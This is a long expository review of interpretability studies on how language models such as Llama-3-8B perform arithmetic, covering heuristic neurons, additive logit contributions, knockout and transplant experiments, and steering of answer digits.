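Naganna and colleagues did run a test against chance on a different question, whether a neuron keeps the same kinds of label when the problem changes from symbols to words or code. They estimated chance agreement by shuffling the labels among the neurons separately for each format. The real agreement was higher than in any shuffle, so the labels do reflect something stable about individual neurons. That may not be the named pattern, since a neuron whose activation grows with the result would wrongly get the same op2 label in every format.

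The shuffled results show how common some labels are. Agreement was the number of label types that two formats share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. After shuffling, it averaged 0.57 in multiplication and only 0.18 in division. Two unrelated multiplication neurons therefore tend to share more than half of their label types, so the labels do little to tell these neurons apart.

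A simple control would be to run the classification on neurons from the same layers that have no effect on arithmetic. The labels would be considerably more convincing if few of those neurons got one, but if many did, we would learn little about the important neurons from the 91%. The rarer labels (identical operands, a particular pair of final digits) are already considerably more convincing than the common ones.

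### Types defined by eye

Nikankin and colleagues identified the five types by recognising shapes in heat maps, which they list as a limitation. They also drew up the types from the same neurons they later labelled, so some of the 91% reflects how well the types fit the examples they came from. On the other hand, the types could miss patterns that have no simple description in terms of digits, ranges and remainders.

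About 290 neurons per operation had no label, and Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern in the ones they inspected. They think some of them may still belong to the bag of heuristics. One unlabelled subtraction neuron, L19 N12469, has 344, 3, 444, 4, 456, 445 and 333 among its top ten tokens. Its value vector evidently has some structure, even if its activations match none of the five types.

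Du and colleagues tried the classification with a much smaller set of labels. Among the 320 neurons in Llama-3-8B with the largest effect on addition, they looked only for those that respond to one particular digit of the result, such as a 6 in the ones place. Only 66 met the same threshold of 0.6. They concluded that the prompts with the strongest activations give an incomplete picture of what a neuron does.

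Du and colleagues' test is not an exact replication, because it leaves out ranges, remainders and everything about the operands. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 would fail their test but pass the original one. They also say that the original method ranks prompts by the absolute size of the activation, which the published algorithm does not mention. If so, a neuron with strongly negative activations on certain prompts would count as responding to them. This is harmless for operand labels, but for result labels, a neuron that lowers the logits of the matching answers could look the same as one that raises them.

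Du and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the three digits of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons together. It was more than 90% accurate for each digit on prompts it had not seen. The neurons thus carry far more information about the digits than the 66 labels suggest, and some of it is in activations well below a neuron's maximum. An intermediate activation can distinguish a result ending in 7 from one ending in 6, but a method that uses only each neuron's highest activations misses this difference.

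## How many small contributions add up to one answer

The classifier that Du and colleagues trained works because it weighs hundreds of activations at once. The model's output step does much the same. It adds up every neuron's contribution to each number's logit, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer. This sum is central to Nikankin and colleagues' account.

### Why the contributions add

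Because the final state at the "=" sign is a running total, the logit of token $i$ splits into one term per component:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{s}\left(b_i + \sum_n h_n\,(v_n \cdot u_i)\right).$$

Here $b_i$ is the total contribution of the embedding and the attention heads, the sum runs over the neurons of all MLP blocks, and $s$ is the scale by which the model divides its final state. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, gives a short proof of the same formula without $s$ and concludes that each neuron's contribution is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons.

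In Llama, the scale $s$ is essentially the root mean square of the state's entries, so a neuron that changes the state also changes $s$ a little. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by freezing $s$ at its value on the given prompt before dividing the output among neurons. Because $s$ is the same for every token, it stretches or shrinks the gaps between the tokens' scores but can't change which token ranks first.

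The more important qualification is that removing an early neuron would also change the activations of later ones. The formula is therefore exact for the activations that occurred in a run, but it only roughly predicts what the model would do without a particular neuron.

Softmax turns the sum of logits into a product of odds. For two candidates $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(b_i-b_j)/s}\prod_n e^{h_n (v_n\cdot u_i \,-\, v_n \cdot u_j)/s}.$$

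Suppose 300 neurons each raise the logit of "158" relative to "148" by 0.02. Each one alone improves the odds of "158" over "148" by about 2%, which would be too small to notice in the output. Together they contribute 6 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 400. A neuron can make its contribution either by raising the logit of "158" or by lowering the logit of "148".

### "226 - 68 =" with invented weights

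Suppose four neurons fire on this prompt, and the rest of the model contributes equally to every number's logit. One neuron adds 1.0 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, and another adds 1.0 to the logits of numbers ending in 8. A third adds 0.5 to the logits of even numbers, and the last adds 0.7 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 160. These amounts are invented, and the real contributions are smaller and far more numerous.

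| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Even | 150 to 160 | Total | Probability among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 52.6% |
| 168 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 26.1% |
| 157 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 11.7% |
| 148 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.6% |

The last column comes from raising $e$ to each total, which gives 24.5, 12.2, 5.5 and 4.5, and dividing each result by their sum, 46.7.

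No single neuron here is enough to identify 158. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, 500 would tie for first place with only the parity neuron, 100 with only the last-digit neuron, 31 with only the wide range neuron, and 11 with only the narrow range neuron. But 158 is the only number that gets all four boosts, because no other number between 150 and 160 ends in 8.

The table makes the result look better than it is because it compares only four candidates, while the model has to choose among all its tokens. For example, 178 also scores 2.5. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, 158 still has the highest total but gets only 1.4% of the probability, because hundreds of low-scoring candidates each get a little. If five neurons implemented each pattern instead of one, every total would be five times as large, and 158 would get 89%. So the model benefits from having many neurons that do nearly the same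 thing, even though the extra ones add no new information about the answer.

Real neurons are less tidy than these. L31 N9208, for example, promotes 254 the most and 259 the least among the numbers in the 250s.

### Why ranges and remainders work together

Numbers with the same remainder modulo $n$ are spaced $n$ apart, so any $n$ consecutive numbers contain exactly one number with a given remainder. The last digit is the remainder modulo 10, so a last digit and a range of ten numbers together determine the answer, though neither does alone. A range of 31 numbers is too wide for this, since it could contain 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for remainders modulo 8 could distinguish these three, which leave remainders of 6, 0 and 2. The model can therefore use fairly wide ranges if it combines them with several kinds of remainder.

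Without remainder neurons, the ranges that other neurons respond to would need very sharp edges. To separate 158 from 157, some neuron would have to respond quite differently to each. A remainder neuron separates neighbouring results easily but responds equally to 158 and 958.

Feucht and colleagues saw the effect of this division of labour in Llama-3.1-8B, where two neurons in layer 18 respond to whether a sum is odd or even. When the researchers set both to zero on calendar questions, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, so the model's predictions were still roughly the right size but less precise.

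*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) plots the final logits for candidate answers from 0 to 198 on randomly chosen sums. The logits rise and fall with a sharp period of 10, as one would expect if last-digit patterns strongly influenced them. They also generally decrease as the candidate answers get larger, so some contribution to the logits seems to favour small answers.

### How few neurons are enough

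Nikankin and colleagues tested how many neurons the model needs to produce the answer by keeping only the most important ones in each layer from 16 to 31 and mean-ablating the rest, along with the attention heads outside the circuit. Keeping the top 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness. The test left the MLP blocks before layer 16 intact, and the other late neurons still contributed their average output. It therefore shows that prompt-to-prompt variation in those neurons matters little, but not that the model could do without them.

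Naganna and colleagues got a similar number when they kept only the neurons that matter in all three of their formats. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached that of the full model at around 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while random sets of the same size did worse. The three formats overlapped most in their top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap fell as lower-ranked neurons were added, so the most important neurons are also the most general.

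Other studies arrive at very different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions:

| Study | Neurons | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 per operation | Layers 16 to 31 together |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 | Addition in layer 18 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 | Addition in layers 18 and 19 |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | About 60% of each relevant layer | Neurons specific to one digit position of a sum |

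Feucht and colleagues silenced all but 28 of the neurons in layer 18, and accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums with two large operands, and the researchers suspect they missed some neurons that deal with size. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identified the eight-neuron group by searching Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. Both experiments leave the other layers untouched, and those layers can do much of the computation. The small numbers therefore count the neurons needed in one or two layers, while the 3,200 covers half the network.

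The 60% in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), also for Llama-3-8B, is harder to reconcile with a sparse circuit. That paper selects neurons with a statistical score instead of patching them, and a neuron's activation can vary with a digit of the answer without affecting the output much. Most neurons in these layers may carry some information about the sum, while only a small share noticeably affects the logits.

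Sparse circuits also occur outside arithmetic. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B account almost fully for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They measured the neurons before the MLP block combines them into its output. Circuits built from the entries of that output were about 100 times larger.

Small groups of neurons can also be highly redundant. Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed some of the neurons and measured the change in output probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any single neuron removed. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. They call this "redundant voting", and the invented example would behave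 the same way with five neurons per pattern. But in another group from the same study, which copies names from the context, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Neither group does arithmetic, so these results leave open which of the two addition resembles.

### Neither a table nor a procedure

A lookup table has one entry per question, so its entry for 226 − 68 would be useless for 226 − 69. The neuron L24 N12439, by contrast, fires on results from 150 to 180, a range that covers both of these questions and more than 4,000 others, and the model uses many neurons to answer each question. Nikankin and colleagues still regard the heuristics as memorised. In their account, the model has memorised a large set of rules and combines them to answer particular questions.

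In column subtraction, by contrast, each step needs the result of the one before. For 226 − 68, the first step borrows to get 16 − 8 = 8, the second borrows again to get 11 − 6 = 5, and 1 is left in the hundreds place. In the example with four neurons, the contributions 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7 add up to 3.2 in any order, and none is an intermediate result that another needs. There is also no borrowing. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the operands, and a range neuron that responds to the approximate size of the difference contributes to 158 whether or not column subtraction would involve a borrow.

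However, the contributions are unordered only in the final addition of logits. A neuron can't respond to results that end in 8 unless its activation depends on both operands in the right way, so some of the arithmetic must happen inside the neurons or before them. Gated neurons are well suited to this because they multiply two factors. Feucht and colleagues describe one, neuron 8887 in layer 18, that does it on questions about the time of day. One factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The product is large only if both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves remainder 1. About 17 of their 28 neurons divide the inputs between the factors like this on calendar questions. None do on plain addition, where both factors respond to both operands.

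Indirect heuristics also imply an order, since a neuron in layer 16 that passes on a fact about op1 has to act before the neurons that use that fact. The model's computation therefore has stages, but the bag of heuristics has no fixed sequence of steps that each produce one digit of the answer.

### How much the four operations share

The important neurons differ between operations, but the lists for two operations share about 70% of their neurons on average. The average overlap score $J$ is 0.54, and two lists of $N$ neurons with score $J$ share $2NJ/(1+J)$ of them. Two random lists of 200 neurons per layer would share only about 45 of their 3,200 neurons across all 16 layers.

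The 45% that Nikankin and colleagues call unique is close to 1 − 0.54, the share of the combined list for two operations that appears on only one of their lists. Only about 30% of the neurons on a single operation's list are missing from another operation's list. Even that overstates uniqueness, because a neuron unique to subtraction would have to be missing from all three other lists.

The neurons are therefore better described as one large shared set, with smaller additions for each operation, than as four separate circuits. Analysing the operations separately still makes sense, because a neuron can be important for two operations and respond to a different pattern in each.

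Shilov and colleagues found one group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 that serves both multiplication and division. It matters for "2*8=", for converting kilometres to miles, and for completing "799 = 17 x" with 47. Without the group, the model's top answer to "799 = 17 x" becomes 43. Addition has its own group, but the method puts each neuron in only one group at a time, so this doesn't show that addition uses different neurons.

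### Accuracy in the four models

Nikankin and colleagues measured how often each model gives the correct answer when the operands lie between 0 and 300 and the answer is a single token. The four models date from 2021 (GPT-J), 2023 (Pythia) and 2024 (both Llama models), so the scores don't show what current models can do.

| Operation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
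| Addition | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Subtraction | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Multiplication | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Division | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Published average | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The published averages match an average over all prompts, not the mean of the four scores above them. Addition and division each have about 90,000 prompts, and multiplication has fewer than 6,000. Multiplication therefore counts for about 2.5% of the Llama averages, so a model could fail at it completely while barely changing its average.

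The scores also limit the evidence for the additive account. The circuit experiments use only prompts that the model answers correctly, which for Pythia-6.9B means about 1,800 of the 45,451 subtraction prompts, and these may well be the easy ones. The results from the two older models therefore support the account only for the little arithmetic that these models can do.

### Multiplication

Llama-3-8B is weakest at multiplication. Its multiplication circuit needs the most attention heads and is the least faithful, and the model's accuracy is only 84%. Even this slightly overstates how well it multiplies, because one of the operands is 0 or 1 in about a fifth of the multiplication prompts with a single-token answer. If the model gets all of these right, its accuracy on the rest is about 80%.

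One likely reason is that the patterns are harder to detect. In subtraction, results from 150 to 180 correspond to 31 consecutive values of op2 for any op1 of at least 180. In multiplication, the same range corresponds to 16 values of op2 when op1 is 2 (75 to 90) but only three when op1 is 12 (13 to 15), so a neuron that detects this range has to follow a curved strip of varying width. The last digits of products are also unevenly distributed. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 27 give a product ending in 0, 12 give one ending in 8, and four give one ending in 1. For sums and differences, every last digit comes from exactly ten pairs.

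Llama-3-70B gets 99% of the products right, so these difficulties do not make multiplication impossible for language models. Llama-3-8B is also more capable than its results on symbolic prompts suggest. On a pool of 2,520 products, Naganna and colleagues measured its accuracy at 75.4% in symbols, 65.3% in word problems and 96.9% in Python code. The gap between symbols and code was even larger in Llama-3.2-1B, at 21.0% and 73.3%. Evidently, both models can work out most of these products, but the symbolic prompt does not always activate the right neurons. Naganna and colleagues support this explanation by transplanting activations between formats.

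### Integer division

Division has few distinct answers, and they are very unevenly distributed. The rounded-down result is 0 whenever op1 is smaller than op2, which is true of half of all legal prompts. A model that always answered "0" would score 0.50, and one that got only the results of 0 and 1 right would score 0.75. The division scores of 0.64 for GPT-J and 0.75 for Pythia-6.9B are therefore much less impressive than they look beside the same models' addition scores.

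It is harder to explain why Llama-3-70B does worse than Llama-3-8B. The scoring rule may contribute, since a model that rounds 47 ÷ 4 up to 12 gets no credit, but Nikankin and colleagues do not discuss it.

With so few possible answers, individual neurons can be nearly specific to one result. L30 N3168 responds in division when the result is between 4 and 6, and its three strongest tokens are "5", "005" and "05". Multi-result neurons are less specific but can be combined in the same way as ranges and remainders. L24 N9306 promotes 1, 2, 7 and 8. If another neuron promoted 4, 5 and 7, an example set from Nikankin and colleagues, only 7 would get a boost from both. On "226 ÷ 30 =", where 7 is the right answer, these two neurons would be enough to put it first, even though neither follows an obvious rule.

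Naganna and colleagues found that faithfulness rises more slowly with the number of neurons for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. They advise caution about division, though, because their symbolic prompts had only about 96 different answers.

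## What happens when the neurons are switched off or transplanted

Adding up contributions shows which neurons push towards "158" in an undisturbed run, but not whether the answer depends on them. Thousands of neurons with overlapping patterns push the same way, so losing some might make no difference. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off selected groups of neurons and counting how many answers changed. Two later studies copied activations between prompts or set them by hand to produce a particular wrong answer.

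### Knockout by type

In their knockout by type, Nikankin and colleagues tested one specific heuristic at a time, such as "op1 is even" or "result from 150 to 180". For each heuristic, they drew 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that don't, all of which the intact Llama-3-8B answers correctly. They set the activation of every neuron with that label to zero and measured accuracy on both sets. For "op1 is even", "226 - 68 =" could be in the fitting set and "227 - 68 =" in the other. Because the same neurons are switched off for both sets, the number of neurons removed can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

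For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit the heuristic than on the others. The average drop was 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95%. The starting accuracy should have been 100%, because the prompts were chosen from those the intact model answered correctly. The 95% may have been taken from the model's average accuracy on all arithmetic prompts, which is the same. Either way, the model still answered roughly two thirds of the prompts correctly. With 100 prompts per set, the accuracy for a single heuristic has a standard error of up to five points, so a small gap for one heuristic is weak evidence, but the average over many is much more reliable.

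Part of this result follows from how the neurons are labeled. A neuron gets a label because it is most active, or contributes most to the correct answer, on prompts that fit the label. Setting an activation of 4 to zero disturbs the model much more than setting an activation of 0.1 to zero, so if the neurons matter at all, knocking them out should do more damage on those prompts. The knockout shows that the neurons matter enough to change final answers, but it doesn't test whether each label describes the right pattern. For example, a neuron whose activation grows with the result could be wrongly labeled "op2 from 0 to 100" and still pass this test.

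### Why most answers survive

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for the partial drop. First, some neurons don't fire on all the prompts their label covers, which the matching threshold of 0.6 allows. For example, a neuron for even op1 may not fire on "226 - 68 =", so removing it has no effect on that prompt. Second, every answer depends on several heuristics, so the remaining ones can still put the right number first.

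The table illustrates the second reason by showing what happens to "226 - 68 =" in the invented four-neuron example when one neuron is missing.

| Neuron removed | Total for 158 | Numbers with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 2.7 | 158 |
| 150 to 180 | 2.2 | 158 |
| 150 to 160 | 2.5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Ends in 8 | 2.2 | 150, 152, 154, 156, 158, 160 |

Removing the parity neuron does no harm because every number that ends in 8 is even. The wide-range neuron is also unnecessary as long as the narrow-range neuron remains. Removing either the narrow-range neuron or the last-digit neuron makes 158 tie with other numbers, and the outcome then depends on the model's other contributions to their scores.

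In a real knockout, heuristics are hard to remove separately because one neuron often has several labels. Removing every neuron for "result from 150 to 180" also removes some labeled for overlapping ranges or digit patterns. The drops for different heuristics therefore overlap, and adding them up doesn't give the total drop.

The surviving answers could also come from a mechanism unrelated to heuristics. Removing one heuristic at a time can't rule this out, because many answers would survive under either explanation.

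### Knockout by prompt

To remove several heuristics at once, Nikankin and colleagues chose which neurons to switch off separately for each prompt. For each prompt the model answered correctly, they listed the heuristics that its operands and correct result fit. For "226 - 68 =", these include "op1 is even", "op2 ends in 8" and "result from 150 to 180". They switched off the neurons with the highest matching scores for these heuristics, up to a set number, and checked whether the answer changed. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons drawn at random from heuristics that the prompt doesn't fit.

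Accuracy fell much further when Nikankin and colleagues removed the fitting neurons than when they removed the other group. This gap appeared in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It was clearer in Llama-3-70B than in the two older models, and they suggest that Llama-3-70B's size and more modern training gave it a better developed bag of heuristics. They found a similar gap in earlier training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

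This result is stronger evidence than the knockout by type. The researchers chose the neurons from the operands and the answer, without looking at their activity on that particular prompt, and still found neurons that the model needed. The result also explains why the earlier drop was only partial, since removing several fitting heuristics together leaves fewer to compensate.

The comparison isn't entirely even, however, because the fitting neurons were those with the highest matching scores, while the others were chosen at random. Neurons with high scores respond more cleanly to their pattern and may have larger effects in general, which could explain part of the gap. A fairer control would have used the highest-scoring neurons from the heuristics that don't fit.

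The list of fitting heuristics also depends on the correct result. Neurons labeled for results from 150 to 180 tend to raise the logits of numbers in that range, so removing them should lower the logit of "158". The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether these contributions decide the answer than about how the neurons detect the range.

### Could the neurons only signal that this is arithmetic?

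A large drop in accuracy after switching off neurons is weak evidence for heuristics unless the drop depends on which numbers are in the prompt. Switching off neurons that only prepare the model to answer with a number, regardless of which numbers it is given, would also ruin its arithmetic.

Du and colleagues found such a drop in Llama-3-8B, which they tested on 10,000 additions with operands and results up to 999, a wider range than the 0 to 300 of the original experiments. Setting the 320 neurons they had identified by patching to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, though these are only about 0.14% of the neurons in layers 16 to 31. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, on average over three draws, when they set 320 random neurons to zero instead. Zeroing neurons that carry a general arithmetic signal would produce the same drop.

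| Experiment | What it compares | Expected if the neurons only signalled "arithmetic" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout by type | Fitting and other prompts, same neurons removed | Equal drops | Larger drop on fitting prompts |
| Knockout by prompt | Fitting and other neurons, same prompts | Equal drops | Much larger drop for fitting neurons |
| Knockout of 320 neurons | Important and random neurons | Large drop for important neurons only | Accuracy of 0.3% against 92.1% |

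Only the two experiments by Nikankin and colleagues distinguish between the explanations, and both are evidence against the neurons only signalling that a prompt is arithmetic. A neuron could still give that signal and also respond to particular numbers, with a constant activation on every arithmetic prompt and an additional one on those numbers. The constant activation would then explain part of the drop on the prompts that don't fit.

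Random neurons are also a weak control because most neurons in these layers do little for arithmetic, as Feucht and colleagues found when they silenced all but 28 neurons in layer 18. Comparing against random neurons mainly shows that the model can lose some neurons without breaking.

### Sums, word problems and code

If the neurons implement facts about numbers, they should matter however one phrases the problem. Naganna and colleagues tested this with symbolic prompts, word problems and Python code in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3-8B, they found between 733 and 803 neurons per operation that matter in all three formats.

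Within each model, the layer at which linear probes could first decode the answer with more than 50% accuracy was also the same for symbols, words and code. It was layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 in the 3B model and layer 14 in the 1B model.

In the keep-only test, a few hundred shared neurons per layer were enough for addition and subtraction. In the knockout test, the researchers removed only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly in every format. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They conclude that the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient for arithmetic in the late layers.

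The intervention was restricted to late layers, so all attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact. These parts have to work out from a word problem which numbers to combine and which operation to use, and then pass this to the last position. The formats probably differ most here, since the reduced network in *All for One* handled symbolic sums but failed on word problems and code. The shared neurons show that the formats converge on the same final stage, but they reveal little about the stages before it.

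All three formats also end with the same kind of token, so some shared neurons might help to write any number between 150 and 180, whether the model computes it, copies it from the text or recalls it as a fact. One could check this with prompts that need no arithmetic but have a number as their answer. If removing the shared neurons also made the model fail on those prompts, the name "arithmetic neurons" would be too narrow.

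### Transplanting activations

A model often solves a problem in one format but fails in another. For such problems, Naganna and colleagues ran the model on the version it solved, saved the activations of the shared neurons, and transplanted them into its run on the symbolic version, which it had gotten wrong.

| Operation | Failed symbolic prompts that the transplant repaired |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | More than 97% |
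| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
| Division, from word problems | About 90% |
| Division, from code | Varies, and falls as the number of neurons grows |

About 50 neurons per layer were enough for addition and subtraction. Transplanting random neurons repaired almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the larger sets for division include neurons with code-specific activations that interfere with the answer in a symbolic prompt.

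Llama-3-8B gets 621 of the 2,520 products in the pool wrong when they are written in symbols, but only 78 wrong when they are written in Python. So at least 543 of the failures in symbols have a correct Python version that a transplant could copy from. If transplants repaired 80% of those failures, accuracy on symbolic products would rise from 75.4% to about 93%.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit across formats and that failures mostly come from wrong activations in it. The transplants only partly support this. When the model evaluates 12 × 34 in Python, its late neurons already favour "408" by the last position, and copying their activations into the prompt "12 × 34 =" copies that preference. The model could then answer 408 even if symbolic prompts like this one normally relied on other neurons. Transplanting random neurons' activations can't test for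 this because they carry no preference for any number.

Transplanting from a problem with different operands would be more informative. If copying the activations from 12 × 35 into "12 × 34 =" made the model answer 420, the neurons would be carrying the answer from one prompt to the other. The repairs would then show that late neurons can write out an answer in any format, which is a weaker claim than that the failed prompt had the right circuit in the wrong state. An answer of 408 would suggest that the neurons carry something more general that lets the model use the prompt's own operands.

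### Do the neurons keep the same role?

Naganna and colleagues also classified the neurons by heuristic separately for each format. They grouped the labels into families such as "range of the result" or "remainder of an operand" and checked whether each shared neuron stayed in the same family. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly across all three formats. They compared this figure with the agreement after shuffling the labels among the neurons.

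| Operation | Exact match in all three formats | Exact match by chance | Overlap between two formats | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The overlap is the share of a neuron's families that two formats have in common. It averages 0.66 here, although the paper's main summary gives 0.75. Both kinds of agreement are clearly above chance, so neurons tend to keep their role.

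An exact match can fail because of a small difference in score. A neuron that scores 0.61 in symbols and 0.59 in code, for example, would pass the threshold only in symbols. But the families ignore the particular numbers, so a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 240 to 270 in code would still be in the family "range of the result" both times.

Exact agreement is lower in the smaller models, averaging about 23% in the 3B model and 17% in the 1B model. The overall mix of labels is more stable. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 808 labels describe a digit pattern in the result when the problems are written in symbols, compared with 800 in code and 758 in words. Labels for the range of a single operand vary more, with 167 in symbols, 96 in code and 175 in words. Even where the totals are similar, many individual neurons could have changed labels.

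The claim of form invariance is therefore well supported for which late neurons matter, but less so for what each neuron does. Comparing each neuron's activations on the same operand pairs in the three formats would test the second point more directly, since it requires neither families nor a threshold.

### Steering the answer to a chosen digit

Knocking out a neuron can break the answer, but it can't show which digit the neuron represents, so Du and colleagues tried to change a correct sum into a specific wrong one. They used the classifier that predicts a digit of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons. Its weights show how strongly each neuron counts towards each digit, so they could rank the neurons for "ends in 6", "ends in 7" and so on.

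In a preliminary test, Du and colleagues zeroed up to 50 of the highest-ranking neurons for one digit. Accuracy dropped steeply on sums whose result had that digit and only mildly on the rest. This matches the result of the knockout by type, although here a classifier chose the neurons. Du and colleagues attribute the mild drop on other sums to superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several different things.

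To steer the answer, they also activated the neurons for the new last digit. The model normally answers "120 + 16 =" with 136. When they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero, then set the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7, the model answered 137. The table shows how often this worked across all pairs of digits.

| Model | Operation | Digit | Neurons per digit | Success |
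|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | Ones | 50 | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | Tens | 50 | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | Hundreds | 100 | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Subtraction | Ones | 150 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Addition | Ones | 50 | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | Addition | Ones | 50 or 640 | 42.3% |

The paper gives both 50 and 640 as the number of neurons for Llama-3-70B.

A general arithmetic signal can't explain these results, because it would not distinguish 137 from 136. Most of the 320 neurons did not qualify for a digit label, but together the 320 control the digits well. A neuron can evidently affect a digit without responding most strongly to it.

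The success rate averages 96% when the old and new digits are neighbours, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours, and 62% when they are five apart. It is lowest, at 21.9%, for changing a final 9 to a 4. Du and colleagues suspect a link to the way the model represents numbers as waves. In the ten failures they list, the model gave the correct sum six times and no answer four times.

For five of the hardest pairs, the researchers also shifted neurons that stand for the last digits of op1 and op2, so that the operands' digits matched the new result. The success rate rose for every pair, and for 9 and 4 it went from 21.9% to 35.3%. There is little other direct evidence that neurons with information about a single operand influence the answer.

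The hundreds digit is the hardest to steer, and steering almost never works for results below 200. Success averages 2.3% for results below 100 and 1.1% for results from 100 to 199. The hundreds digit places a result within a range of 100 numbers, and many range neurons outside the selected group may still favour the original range. Du and colleagues do not test this explanation.

They explain the successes by how cleanly the highest-ranking neurons separate one digit from the others. With $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ for the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation on sums with the chosen digit, and $\mu_o$ and $\sigma_o$ for the same quantities on all other sums, they compute

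$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mu_s - \mu_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_o^2}},$$

a signal-to-noise ratio. If a neuron's activation averages -4 on sums that end in 7 and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the ratio is about -2.8. Only its size matters, since a strongly negative activation is as informative as a positive one. The highest-ranking neurons have the largest ratios on average. Choosing neurons by this ratio alone works much better than choosing them at random but clearly worse than using the classifier, probably because the classifier also takes into account how the neurons complement each other.

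Steering towards the correct digit also fixed 213 of the 388 errors Llama-3-8B made in the ones digit, or 55%. The correct digit has to be known in advance, so this isn't a way to make the model better at arithmetic. It does suggest that in many of these cases the rest of the answer was already right.

### Zero or average

The effect of an ablation depends on what one puts in place of the original activation. For a neuron with activation $h$ and value vector $v$, zero ablation changes the running state by $-hv$ and mean ablation changes it by $(\bar h - h)v$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $h$ across prompts, the average squared sizes of these changes are

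$$(\sigma^2 + \bar h^2)\,\lVert v \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\,\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over arithmetic prompts. If a neuron has an average activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in its activation is ten times as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation. If its activation is 3 on every arithmetic prompt, only zero ablation has any effect.

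A neuron that only signalled "this is arithmetic" would be of this last kind. Nikankin and colleagues calculate average activations over arithmetic prompts, so mean ablation would leave the neuron's signal in place and their faithfulness score can't reveal it. Zero ablation would reveal the signal, but without a further comparison the neuron would look like part of the calculation.

The knockout by type zeroes the same group of neurons on the fitting prompts and the others. Both sets lose the same constant push, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the numbers in the prompts. The 29-point drop itself is less informative, since it may include damage from losing that push. The knockout by prompt compares two different groups of neurons whose average activations may differ, so the constant push may not cancel out. Repeating it with mean ablation would show how much this matters.

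Replacing a neuron's activation with its average isn't neutral either. Suppose the activation is 4 on the 9.3% of subtraction prompts with a result from 150 to 180, and 0 on the rest. The average on subtraction is about 0.37, so mean ablation makes the neuron slightly promote results in that range on every prompt.

All of these interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. When Du and colleagues set 50 neurons to zero and another 50 to a fixed average, later layers receive a state unlike any that occurred in training. The resulting disturbance in those layers may cause a wrong or missing answer, as it may have in the four cases where the model gave no number. A specific, predicted wrong answer such as 137 is hard to explain that way, so this is less of a problem for steering than for knockouts.

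### Only correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues ran both knockouts only on prompts that the intact model answers correctly. This is reasonable, because the model has no correct answers to lose on other prompts, but some of its correct answers are close calls that almost any disturbance can change.

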